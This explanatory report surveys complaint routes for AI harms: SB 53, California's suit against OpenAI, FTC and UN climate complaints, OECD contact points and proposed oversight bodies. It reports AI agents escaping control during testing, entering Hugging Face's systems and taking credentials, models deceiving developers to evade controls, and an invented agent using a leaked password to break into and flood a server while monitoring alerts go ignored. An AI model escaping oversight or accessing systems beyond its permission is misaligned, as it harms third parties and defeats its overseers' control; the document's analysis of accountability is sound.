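| When it is due | Within 15 days of discovering the incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No deadline, since reporting is voluntary |
| What the office must do | Review it | Nothing, although it may review it |
| What the office must tell the sender | Nothing | Nothing |
| What the public sees | A yearly summary of reviewed incidents, without names | The same summary, if the office reviewed the report |

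The public route includes only the intake step of a complaint mechanism. The office must give people a way to send reports, but it doesn't have to reply or decide whether to examine them. The state also exempts these reports from its public records law, so journalists can't use that law to find out what people sent.

The definition of a critical safety incident excludes most of the harm that affected people suffer. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It also covers the theft of a model, or the loss of control over one, if somebody dies or is physically injured. Finally, it covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

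The sexual pictures don't fit any of these. The loss of control that led to the attack on Hugging Face in July doesn't seem to either, because nobody was physically hurt. Someone reporting it might argue that the agents had deceived OpenAI, but they would need to know what the agents had done inside its systems. With a narrow definition, an emergency office doesn't have to sort through every bad chatbot answer, but it can offer little to an ordinary victim.

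The office's first yearly summary is due from 1 January 2027. Until it appears, outsiders have no official figures on how many people have used the route. Even then, the figures will exclude reports that the office chose not to review.

Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties, which reach $1 million per violation. If a member of the public sends in a correct report and nothing happens, she can't sue the developer under the law herself.

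### The Midas Project's allegation

The law gives outsiders new grounds for complaint. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and they may not make misleading statements about whether they do. The state can now enforce what used to be a voluntary promise.

The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, tried to use this within weeks. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and for the first time treated a model as having "high" cybersecurity capability under its framework. The framework calls for special safeguards against a model that deceives its operators or sabotages their work. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them, breaking its own safety commitments and therefore California law.

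OpenAI answered that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to act on its own over long periods, and it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

The International Finance Corporation also defended itself by disputing what its own policy covered, but investigators in that case could read its files and offer a competing interpretation. The Midas Project had only published documents to work from, so it could argue about the framework's wording but could not test OpenAI's judgement that the model lacked the necessary autonomy. That judgement depends on evaluations OpenAI ran itself.

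California's Department of Justice, which Bonta heads, would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. Prosecutors have good reason for this policy, since announcing an investigation can damage a company that did nothing wrong. But it also means complainants can't tell whether their letter led to an investigation or went unread. No enforcement action over the release appears to be public.

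### California sues over the Hugging Face attack

Nine months later, on 30 September 2026, Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for records, over different conduct. The subpoena was part of an investigation that had begun with the Hugging Face attack, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In August, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) had issued its own subpoena about the July intrusion.

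On 16 November California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of removing protections from its models during training and testing while assuring the public that it kept the models under strict control. It calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a company culture that put growth and speed before safety. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

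California makes two claims against OpenAI. The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges misleading statements about safety and unauthorised access to other people's systems. The second claim is public nuisance, which concerns harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state argues that unsafe testing has too little social value to justify the danger it creates for companies, public bodies and anyone online.

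These laws suit an attorney general because their limits on private plaintiffs don't apply to him. A private person can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if she has lost money or property, and over a public nuisance only if it has injured her in a way the rest of the public has not shared. Hugging Face might meet both conditions. Someone whose hospital or bank only faces a greater risk of attack would meet neither, but Bonta can sue on behalf of everyone in her position.

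The nuisance claim may be harder to win than the claim about misleading statements. It has some support in California, where an appeal court in 2017 upheld a nuisance judgment against former makers of lead paint. But that paint was already in people's homes, while much of the danger here comes from attacks that haven't happened.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have hurt nobody. System owners can't tell from the number whether they were victims.

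One attorney general's office complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state sued less than seven weeks after the September subpoena, which is a short time for a large production of documents, so no one can judge the accusation of stonewalling until OpenAI responds. The lawsuit gives the state another way to get the records, because a judge can order a party to produce them.

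The complaint also gives one side's account of how OpenAI learned of its loss of control. It says OpenAI claimed to have found out only when Hugging Face told it. But according to OpenAI's technical report in August, its own staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face.

### What the state wants from the court

California wants orders that would make OpenAI monitor its agents and test them in secure environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Many complainants want changes of this kind, but few could obtain them alone. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, reports that the state accuses OpenAI of never building the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework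 called for. An order could therefore require the company to do something it had already promised.

The state also asks for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be much larger if the court instead counted, for example, misleading statements or people misled. The state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and return money or property it gained through unfair competition.

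Little of what the state is seeking would reach the victims. KPBS describes the state as seeking monetary damages, but the complaint's title lists penalties and equitable relief, meaning court orders that stop or undo wrongdoing. Penalties go to public funds. OpenAI took credentials and code from Hugging Face, not money, so an order to return its gains might not pay for Hugging Face's clean-up. Hugging Face is not a party to the case and would have to bring its own claim to recover those costs.

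OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the leading AI companies had found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He pointed to OpenAI's published reports, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying misbehaving agents, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Anthropic and Meta have also reported that their systems broke into places they shouldn't have. It is fair to ask why the state has sued only OpenAI, but the other companies' incidents are not a defence to the charge that OpenAI misdescribed its own precautions.

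The complaint draws heavily on OpenAI's voluntary disclosures, which gives developers a reason to disclose less. Bonta would have had less to quote from a developer that had published nothing. Mandatory reporting would weaken this incentive, but SB 53 defines an incident too narrowly to cover much of the alleged conduct. No court has yet ruled on the state's claims.

Other attorneys general have focused on people hurt in conversations with ChatGPT. On 14 October 2026, eight of them each sued OpenAI in their own state courts, alleging that it had advertised ChatGPT as safe even though its design seriously endangered children and other vulnerable people (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). The alleged harms include dangerous medical advice and the encouragement of paranoia, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI replied that it had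 built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

The man who went to hospital after following a chatbot's advice about two medicines might recognise his own case in those suits. If he lives in one of the eight states, his complaint could become evidence, but he would not be a party. A settlement could change how ChatGPT answers questions like his without anyone examining the answer he received.

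### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal law against unfair and deceptive business practices. Private parties can't sue under that law, so they have to ask the agency to act. Advocacy groups file long legal complaints, and consumers fill out a form on the FTC's website.

In March 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group in Washington, asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI and stop further commercial releases of GPT-4, then its newest model. The group called the model biased, deceptive and a risk to privacy and public safety. The FTC did not stop the releases, but that July the press obtained a 20-page demand in which the agency ordered OpenAI to answer questions about false statements its models made about real people and about its handling of personal data.

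The group had reason to think the agency had taken up its concerns, but it learned of the investigation from a leak. The FTC normally keeps its investigations confidential, and it can close one without publishing its findings or giving the complainant an explanation. The demand also shows that the agency has far more power than an outsider to get answers. Those answers would have been useful to Arve Hjalmar Holmen, the Norwegian whom ChatGPT falsely called a murderer.

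Individual consumers can expect even less. The FTC tells them that it doesn't resolve individual reports. It adds the reports to a database, which it shares with other law enforcement agencies, and looks for patterns. This makes sense for an agency that receives millions of reports a year, many of them about small frauds. One person's report may help justify a case against a company that has deceived thousands.

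The public saw some of the reports about ChatGPT in October 2025, after the magazine *WIRED* obtained 200 of them through a freedom of information request. They dated from January 2023 to August 2025. Most concerned ordinary consumer problems, such as subscriptions that customers couldn't cancel. A few described serious psychological harm. A mother in Utah reported that ChatGPT was advising her son, who was having delusions, to stop taking his prescribed medication, and telling him that his parents were dangerous.

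These are unverified accounts, and 200 reports from a product's hundreds of millions of users can't show how common such harm is. People who blame themselves, or don't know that the FTC accepts such reports, will not have filed one. Some who did said they had been unable to reach anyone at OpenAI. The agency could add their reports to its database, but it had no duty to ask the company for an answer or to tell complainants whether anyone had investigated.

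## Harm spread over everyone: the climate complaint against OpenAI

A state attorney general can sue over a harm the whole public shares, but only on behalf of their own state. Climate change hurts people in every country, and no public officer represents them all. In early December 2026, two non-profits therefore complained to the United Nations about OpenAI's greenhouse gas emissions. They were ClientEarth, a group of environmental lawyers based in London, and Leitmotiv, a Dutch research and advocacy group that works on digital technology.

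They complained to the special procedures of the UN Human Rights Council. These are unpaid independent experts, working alone or in groups, whom the Council appoints to monitor a subject or a country. They include the Working Group on Business and Human Rights and the special rapporteur on climate change, according to Infobae's *Dos organizaciones denunciaron a OpenAI ante la ONU por las emisiones* (2026).

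### The claim and OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's models run in data centres that get much of their electricity from fossil fuels. The emissions add to climate change, which damages harvests, water supplies and health, and people have human rights to food, water and health. Under the UN Guiding Principles, a company should find out whether it contributes to such harm and act to prevent it. ClientEarth and Leitmotiv say OpenAI has done neither. As of mid-October 2026, they had found no plan to cut its emissions fast enough for the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C, no public human rights policy, and no evidence that it assesses how its emissions affect people's rights.

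The link between climate change and human rights is well supported. The International Court of Justice recognised it in a July 2025 advisory opinion on the duties of states, so applying it to a company takes a further step. Writing for the two complainants in *Why OpenAI's Climate Impact is a Human Rights Issue*, Nowak and van Veen (2026) say the Guiding Principles are among the "legal standards corporations are bound by", but the principles aren't binding.

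Almost every company contributes to climate change, so the complainants also need a reason to single out OpenAI. They argue that it has a particular responsibility because it is "at the center of the AI boom", according to Bot Mutiny's *ClientEarth and Leitmotiv File UN Complaint Over OpenAI Emissions, WIRED Reports* (2026). They also chose it because it has published no clear climate targets or sustainability reports, according to ITPro's *Lawyers challenge OpenAI with complaint to the UN Human Rights Council*. In August, Raimonde and Maxwell's *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* (2026) reported that Anthropic was also skipping climate disclosures ahead of a stock market listing.

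The complainants want the UN experts to clarify OpenAI's responsibilities on climate change and what information it must share, according to Leitmotiv's *Leading AI company OpenAI faces legal action over climate impact* (2026). The request is modest for a complaint about severe harm, and it suits a procedure that cannot award money.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company works with partners who prioritise clean energy and wants to use its purchasing power to help utilities add more of it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces human rights complaint over climate emissions*. The spokesperson also said "we have a responsibility to reduce our impact on the climate", so the remaining dispute is over how much OpenAI must do and disclose. The reported reply includes no emissions figure or target.

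### Where 115.78 megatonnes comes from

Leitmotiv estimates that OpenAI's activity could release an additional 115.78 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent between 2026 and 2030. This unit measures other greenhouse gases by the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. Some reports give more than 127 million tons, which is almost certainly the same estimate in American short tons (115.78 × 1.102 ≈ 127.6).

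Without emissions data from OpenAI, Leitmotiv started from the company's computing capacity, measured by the electrical power it needs. Infobae describes the main steps:

1. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, a figure that the complainants say its finance chief confirmed.
2. In April 2026 it announced that it had reached 10 gigawatts.
3. The model adds 5 gigawatts a year until capacity reaches 30 gigawatts in 2030, the target in an investor memo that the complaint cites.
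4. It counts the emissions from making servers and graphics processors, from leasing data centres, and from the electricity they use.

The second step looks the weakest. Capacity would have had to grow fivefold in about four months, and companies often announce power they have contracted for but not yet switched on. If Leitmotiv treated all 10 gigawatts as running in 2026, its starting figure was too high.

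A rough calculation shows how much the other assumptions matter. Capacity of 10 gigawatts in 2026, rising by 5 a year to 30 in 2030, adds up to 100 gigawatt-years, or 876 billion kilowatt-hours at full power. The average American grid emits roughly 350 grams per kilowatt-hour, so the electricity alone would produce about 307 megatonnes, more than two and a half times Leitmotiv's total. Leitmotiv presumably assumed that much of the capacity starts late, runs below full power or uses cleaner electricity. These assumptions are reasonable, but a small change in any of them could move the total by tens of megatonnes.

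The estimate could also be too low. It omits network connections and extra storage because Leitmotiv considered the available data unreliable. Max Schulze, a co-founder of Leitmotiv, told WIRED that the estimate also covers only grid power, although a growing share of data centres are building their own gas plants, as Bot Mutiny reports.

When the complainants say OpenAI's emissions could exceed those of Norway and Ireland combined, they are comparing five years of OpenAI's emissions with one year of the two countries', which makes OpenAI's figure sound larger than it is. OpenAI would average about 23 megatonnes a year, somewhat more than a fifth of what Norway and Ireland emit together.

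### Who has better numbers

OpenAI could replace many of these assumptions with records of its own or its suppliers' electricity use. That use is much harder for outsiders to measure. Alex de Vries-Gao, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, says technology companies usually don't separate hardware used for AI from their other hardware, and that it is difficult to establish where the servers are and what powers them. His comments appear in Head Topics' *شکایت حقوقی اوپنایآی از سوی سازمان ملل بابت انتشارات اقلیمی*, a Persian summary of a Euronews report.

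In June 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on the major AI companies to disclose their carbon, water and land footprints and to power all data centres with renewable energy by 2030, according to UN University's *UN Secretary-General launches AI Environmental Transparency Initiative* (2026). Companies can ignore a general appeal more easily than a letter addressed to them by name.

California may get some of the data first. Its climate disclosure law requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their direct emissions (scope 1), such as those from their own gas turbines, and emissions from the energy they buy (scope 2). The filings were due on 10 November 2026, and the regulator plans to publish them in early February, according to The Straits Times.

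Those filings could reveal less than campaigners hope, because OpenAI could comply fully in the first year and still leave out much of what Leitmotiv tried to estimate. OpenAI has traditionally relied on other companies' infrastructure, and the complainants argue that this doesn't remove its responsibility, according to Playtech's *OpenAI, reclamată la ONU din cauza impactului inteligenței artificiale asupra climei*. But companies that rent computing from a cloud provider commonly count the emissions under scope 3, which covers suppliers and customers, and California's law doesn't require scope 3 reports until 2027.

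### From a submission to a published letter

The Human Rights Council's 2007 code of conduct for its experts lets them take complaints from victims and from any person or organisation that acts in good faith and has direct or reliable knowledge of the alleged violations. A complaint must describe the facts and cannot rest only on news reports. The experts can reject it if it is plainly unfounded or politically motivated. Complainants pay no fee and don't have to go to a national court first.

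The experts then decide whether to act. In a letter of allegation, they can set out what they have heard and ask the company for an explanation. They often write to the governments concerned as well. Natascha Hospedales, a lawyer at ClientEarth, told Bloomberg that the experts could use such a letter to ask about OpenAI's business activities and relationships that contribute to climate harm. ITPro describes the letter as the next step, but it is optional. According to Infobae, the UN had not confirmed by 4 December that it would take up the complaint.

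A company that receives a letter normally has 60 days to reply. The experts keep the correspondence confidential during that time, then publish the letter and any reply in a UN database. OpenAI could answer in full, reply briefly or not reply at all. The experts cannot fine it, inspect its records or order it to cut emissions. If they decide not to write to OpenAI, they do not have to give the complainants a reason.

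The procedure can still influence other institutions. An earlier ClientEarth complaint led UN experts in 2023 to warn the Saudi oil company Aramco and its financiers about the climate impact of their business. Lawyers later cited the warning in a case against the Dutch bank ING, although the citation doesn't show that the warning affected the outcome. ClientEarth hopes that a favourable answer about OpenAI will provide "a new tool for holding the AI companies to account" in court.

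### Forty cents of a farmer's loss

A farmer who loses $1,000 worth of maize in a drought has suffered an injury she can describe and measure, but she can't tell how much of it OpenAI caused. The world emits roughly 57 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, and Leitmotiv's estimate for OpenAI averages 23 million, or about 0.04%. Even if climate change caused the entire loss and a court divided it by current emissions, OpenAI's share would be 40 cents.

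A lawyer would cost her far more than that. She would also have to show that climate change caused this particular drought, and she would need emissions data that OpenAI hasn't published. Yet a company whose emissions cost each of a billion people 40 cents would have done $400 million of damage. Because no single claim is worth bringing, the company may never be held responsible for the total.

Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, brought a claim of this kind against the German power company RWE. He asked it to pay less than half a percent of the cost of flood protection below a glacial lake, to match its share of historical emissions. In May 2025 a court in Hamm accepted that a large emitter could in principle be liable for such a small share, but dismissed his claim because the risk to his own house was too low. He could point to a specific house and to researchers' estimates of RWE's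 emissions over many decades. A claimant against OpenAI would struggle to find comparable figures.

The special procedures don't require a complainant to be a victim. ClientEarth and Leitmotiv had to present credible information about harm, but they didn't have to trace a particular person's loss to a data centre. They relied on a model of emissions and existing research on climate change. Hospedales considers the complaint unprecedented because it concerns one company's contribution to climate change worldwide, whereas earlier disputes concerned local damage.

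### Who chose the representatives

Nobody elected ClientEarth or Leitmotiv to speak for the people climate change harms. The World Bank's Inspection Panel asks for at least two affected people or a representative with their written authority, and a non-profit needs a person's mandate to represent them under the GDPR. The special procedures have neither requirement. Leitmotiv's co-founder Christiaan van Veen said that "all inhabitants of this planet have a stake" in knowing more about OpenAI's emissions, but they may not agree on what to do about those emissions.

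The two groups chose the company, the legal argument and the remedy. The farmer might have preferred money for irrigation to a published emissions report. Someone who works at a data centre might oppose the complaint altogether. ClientEarth also has its own reasons to seek a statement that would help in later lawsuits. That may not be the most useful outcome for someone who needs support this year.

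These are smaller problems than they would be in a lawsuit. A settlement in an American class action can end the claims of people who never hired the lawyers, so a judge has to check that those lawyers represented them fairly. A UN letter doesn't take away anyone's right to sue or to complain separately. The farmer loses nothing if ClientEarth argues badly, except that the experts may be less willing to hear a similar complaint later.

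She doesn't gain much directly either. If the experts agree with the complainants and OpenAI follows their advice, it might publish its emissions and adopt a plan to reduce them. Everyone would benefit a little from lower emissions, but nobody would receive compensation for damage that has already happened, such as the loss of a crop or a home. Under the Guiding Principles, a company that has contributed to harm should help repair it, but the principles include no method for dividing a payment among billions of people. For harm this widespread, changing the company's conduct is a more practical remedy than compensation.

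### The neighbours of the Memphis turbines

People who live beside a data centre are in a much better position to complain about its exhaust. In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, opened a large computing centre called Colossus in southwest Memphis, Tennessee, and powered it partly with gas turbines. Gas turbines release nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, and formaldehyde. Nearby areas, including the historically Black neighbourhood of Boxtown, already had heavy industry.

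In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal non-profit, used aerial photographs to count 35 turbines at the site. xAI had no air pollution permit for them. Local officials held that temporary turbines could run for up to 364 days without one, but the campaigners disputed this.

The federal Clean Air Act lets private parties sue polluters over certain breaches after giving 60 days' notice. In June 2025 lawyers for the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, gave xAI that notice. On 2 July the Shelby County Health Department granted xAI a permit that allowed 15 turbines and limited their emissions, and opponents appealed. The dispute also spread to Southaven, just across the state line in Mississippi, where xAI installed turbines for a second computing centre.

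Many of the neighbours wanted the turbines to stop, and that hadn't happened. But they had a permit decision to challenge and a statute that let them go to court. The group was small enough to organise, and their lawyers could name people who breathed the exhaust. They could also gather some of the evidence without xAI's help, because anyone flying over the site can count the turbines.

The same turbines release carbon dioxide, which adds to the warming that harms the farmer. A Memphis resident can challenge the formaldehyde emissions under local air pollution rules, but the farmer has no similar procedure for the carbon dioxide. A court order that replaced the turbines with grid electricity might clean up the neighbourhood's air, but a distant power station could still emit carbon dioxide that adds to the warming.

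### Complaints to OECD contact points

ClientEarth and Leitmotiv could have considered another international procedure, which places more duties on the body receiving the complaint. It is part of the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. The Guidelines are recommendations to companies, but each of the about 50 governments that support them must run a national contact point to handle complaints that a company has not followed them.

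A person or organisation with a legitimate interest in the matter can file a complaint, including a charity or trade union that represents others. The contact point aims to complete an initial assessment in about three months. It checks who the complainant is, whether evidence supports the complaint, and whether the company is linked to the alleged harm. If the case passes, the contact point offers mediation or other talks. It then publishes a final statement, with any recommendations, and aims to finish the process in about a year.

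| | UN special procedures | OECD contact points |
|---|---|---|
| Who may complain | Anyone acting in good faith with reliable information | A person or organisation with a legitimate interest |
| First decision | Experts choose whether to write to the company | The office must assess the complaint |
| If it goes no further | No published reasons | A public statement with reasons |
| What the company is asked to do | Answer a letter, normally within 60 days | Join mediation |
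| What the public receives | The letter and any reply | A final statement, often with recommendations |
| Binding force | None | None |

A company can refuse to take part, and the contact point cannot seize its records. Some contact points then state whether the company followed the Guidelines, but others, including the American one, have traditionally avoided such findings. A complaint about OpenAI's worldwide emissions would probably go to the American contact point, which is part of the State Department. The two groups might reasonably prefer independent UN experts.

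The Guidelines set a more precise standard for climate complaints than the UN principles do. Under their 2023 revision, companies should adopt and report on science-based targets for reducing emissions, including scope 3 emissions as far as the available information allows. An office could compare what OpenAI has published with this standard without first deciding how a tonne of carbon affects the right to food.

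In 2026 the OECD added guidance on due diligence for AI, meaning how a company should find and deal with harm connected to its business. The guidance applies to suppliers of AI inputs, developers and companies that use AI, so it could cover the firm that runs a data centre as well as the developer that rents it. It follows the OECD's usual six steps, from adopting a policy to helping repair harm, and stresses consulting affected people at every step.

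OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups that lobbied for stronger wording, was disappointed that the guidance doesn't list or illustrate the wide range of human rights and environmental harms that AI can cause. OECD Watch still advises campaigners to cite the text in complaints. For a climate complaint, the guidance would mostly help show what a careful process looks like, while the 2023 Guidelines are a clearer basis for demanding emissions targets.

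No published contact-point case appears to concern the training or release of a frontier model. Rohingya refugees have brought a complaint against Meta over the spread of hatred on Facebook in Myanmar. That case concerned a social network, so it offers little guidance on how a contact point would judge a model developer's safety tests or electricity use.

### When a right to know comes without a right to complain

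Publishing OpenAI's emissions would solve part of the evidence problem, but the farmer would still need somewhere to present the figures. In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in North Carolina's rules for the state government's own AI systems. They interviewed nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council and examined 49 governance documents from 19 states. An AI model helped code the texts, and people reviewed the results.

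The researchers distinguish a duty placed on an agency from a right that an affected person can invoke. North Carolina already directs its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but the document that sets this duty says it creates no enforceable right. The state's AI-specific procedures for challenging and correcting its decisions remain advisory. If an agency doesn't tell a resident that software influenced her benefits, she cannot use the notice rule to make it tell her.

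Recourse also depends on who caused the harm. The enforcement provisions that Gaikwad and colleagues found, some enacted and some only proposed, target offenders, creators and developers. The state's 2026 plan addresses harm from the state's own systems through recommendations scheduled for 2026 and 2027. The researchers observe that diffuse harms rarely produce organised parties or a clear wrongdoer. The law can punish someone who makes a fake sexual picture, but a faulty public system may harm people through many small decisions by different officials.

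Their evidence comes mainly from one state and concerns a government, not a frontier developer, but the distinction between duties and rights still applies to ClientEarth's request. If UN experts persuaded OpenAI to publish its yearly emissions, the public would know more, but the farmer would have no new right to demand a correction or an emissions cut.

### One wrong rule and many separate complaints

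Some diffuse harm consists of thousands of individual injuries with the same hidden cause. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied Avola, software that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who qualifies for welfare. Avola applies fixed rules that specialists translate from welfare law, and it doesn't learn from data. Caseworkers consult the result before making their own decisions.

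The researchers asked eight people, drawn from the city's staff, civil society organisations and municipal ombudsmen, to map how the system works and what could go wrong. The participants identified dangers that the city's public register of algorithms alone would not have revealed, including wrongly denied benefits, declining performance and people's inability to contest wrongful decisions. With so few participants, the study can identify possible failures but not measure how often they happen.

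Handling complaints one at a time could hide such a failure. If a specialist codes an income limit incorrectly, the software may give the same wrong advice to everyone whose income is near that limit. A resident who appeals might persuade her caseworker to correct the decision in her case. The city would then record her complaint as resolved, but the software would still apply the faulty rule to the next applicant. Staff would notice the common cause only if someone compared the cases and examined the software.

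An ombudsman is well placed to do this. Dutch municipal ombudsmen report to the elected city council and hear disputes that residents could not settle with the city, which must cooperate with their investigations. De Troya and colleagues argue that such intermediaries should have a larger role in overseeing algorithms, because people can recognise that they have suffered an injustice even when they lack the legal or technical knowledge to prove it.

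ClientEarth and Leitmotiv do some of this work in the OpenAI case by gathering evidence that no farmer could collect alone. But they have no public mandate to investigate OpenAI, and they had to estimate its emissions because the company doesn't have to show them its records.

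## Proposals for an independent complaints body at AI developers

People harmed by AI can rarely count on the company responsible to investigate. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), a study of about 1,060 AI incidents, found formal investigations in 357 of them. Governments and regulators led 220 of these, while AI companies led only 72, often with little transparency. Figma, a design software company, reviewed an AI feature suspected of copying other people's designs and never fully disclosed what it found.

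Several writers have proposed more independent bodies to examine AI developers. They explain in detail who should sit on these bodies and who should fund them, but say much less about who could ask the bodies to act.

### Who could start a case

In July 2026, Yoshino and Lemos, both members of Meta's Oversight Board, urged AI companies to set up bodies that publish reasoned opinions on whether a company has kept to its stated values. Funding would be irrevocable. Members would serve fixed, staggered terms, and nobody could remove them without cause. The company would have to respond publicly to every decision, whether binding or advisory.

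Yoshino and Lemos find that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust falls short of these standards. Directors chosen by the trust now hold a majority on Anthropic's board, but the trust's governing agreement is not public and its trustees serve only one-year terms. Yoshino and Lemos do not specify who could bring a case to the bodies they propose. They may intend users to do so, as at Meta, but a body could meet all their conditions and still hear only the questions a company chose to send it.

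*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each developer state publicly who inside the company can stop a dangerous system, who outside it checks that decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check. A body of five to seven people would judge the answers. An adequate answer would name a person, a date and a number, and either describe a way of stopping the system that someone had used or tested, or admit that nobody had done so. Members would serve three-year terms, and only their fellow members could remove them.

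This body would read companies' answers without inspecting their models, and would take no complaints. The paper's appendix lists 50 older safeguards, including the ombudsman, and comments that "Someone needs that job against the machine". But the plan for the new body doesn't give it that job. (Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.)

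The Just Security article by a founding Oversight Board member comes closer to giving affected people a role. It proposes several layers of oversight, including independent boards, civil society watchdogs, academic labs and "user councils". An outside body would choose its own members and make binding decisions, ideally with money from an industry-wide fund. But the article doesn't explain who would sit on a user council or whether a company would have to respond to it. A user council might also leave out people harmed by a product they have never used.

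*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits in which independent experts examine training processes and governance records, interview staff, and compare a company's conduct with its own safety policies, the law and industry practice. A serious incident could trigger a review between regular audits, but an injured person couldn't start one. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) proposes giving internal safety teams job protection, separate funding and direct access to the board, but it doesn't include a way for them to hear from outsiders.

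A few proposals focus on affected people. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025), a guide for companies, proposes letting individuals complain directly to the company, which would appoint a "Complaint Oversight Officer". In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, called for an AI ombudsman to support any person or organisation affected by AI, according to Tech Monitor's *UK AI regulation must be stronger to match global tech leadership ambitions*.

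ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that the British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended a statutory AI body in September 2026. The body would be the central contact point for people's concerns and could impose sanctions. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) write in *AI & Human Rights* that it could also test systems before release and withdraw risky ones. Neither account says that the body would have to examine the concerns it receives.

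| Proposal | What starts an examination | Can an affected person start one? |
|---|---|---|
| Company body modelled on Meta's board | Not specified | Not specified |
| Body that judges developers' answers | A deadline, then updates every six months | No |
| Layered oversight with user councils | Individual cases and the body's own initiative | Possibly, but the route is undefined |
| Frontier AI audits | A schedule, a major release or a serious incident | No |
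| Protected internal safety teams | The team's own work | No |
| Complaint officer inside the company | A complaint | Yes, but the company handles it |
| AI ombudsman | A request from someone affected | Yes |
| Statutory AI body | Its own monitoring or a concern someone raises | She could raise a concern, with no stated right to an examination |

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to apply the World Bank's inspection model to an AI developer. *Foundations for the Future* (2021) comes closest by suggesting an investigator for AI, a role it compares to the European Ombudsman's. The investigator would be a public institution rather than part of a company's governance.

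### An invented complaint

In this invented case, two volunteers maintain a small free program that converts map files. On 2 March, a frontier developer is testing the programming skills of its AI agent. The agent finds a password in one of the project's public logs, enters the server that builds new versions, and floods it with test jobs. The server is down for nine days, and 340 users install a broken version. The volunteers spend 120 hours on repairs.

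The case could go to either of two bodies. Their rules are also invented but borrow from existing mechanisms and the proposals above. One is a three-person panel that reports to the safety committee of the developer's board. The other is an external body that several developers fund together and have agreed by contract to obey.

At the notice stage, the volunteers have the times of the intrusion, some network addresses and an account name that mentions the developer, but no proof. Both bodies would therefore accept the question "Was this your agent?" and make the company search its records and answer within five working days. The external body has an advantage because it could ask all its member companies at once. If the agent belonged to a competitor, the panel could tell the volunteers only that it wasn't this developer's.

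Complaints would have to be in writing, as they are at the World Bank Inspection Panel, but a short description with the server logs attached would be enough. The volunteers wouldn't need an account with the developer. As soon as they filed, the developer would have to preserve its own logs, because routine deletion could destroy the evidence before anyone decided whether the complaint was eligible.

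Complainants would have to be outside the company and show plausible harm plausibly linked to its conduct. They would have to give the company 15 working days to respond, and file within a year of learning whose agent was involved. The volunteers meet these conditions. One complainant should be enough, because the World Bank's minimum of two would exclude a software project with a single maintainer.

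The 340 users could join the complaint, or a software foundation could represent those who authorised it in writing. Once a complaint met the conditions, the body would have to investigate it, and neither managers nor directors could vote to stop the investigation.

### Which promises count

Suppose the developer's published safety framework promises to monitor tests "as appropriate" and to keep agents off the internet during tests unless the head of security approves an exception. The investigators find that she approved access to one site that stores software packages. The agent used that site to reach the rest of the internet. An alert went off three hours later, but an engineer marked it as harmless and the test continued for four days.

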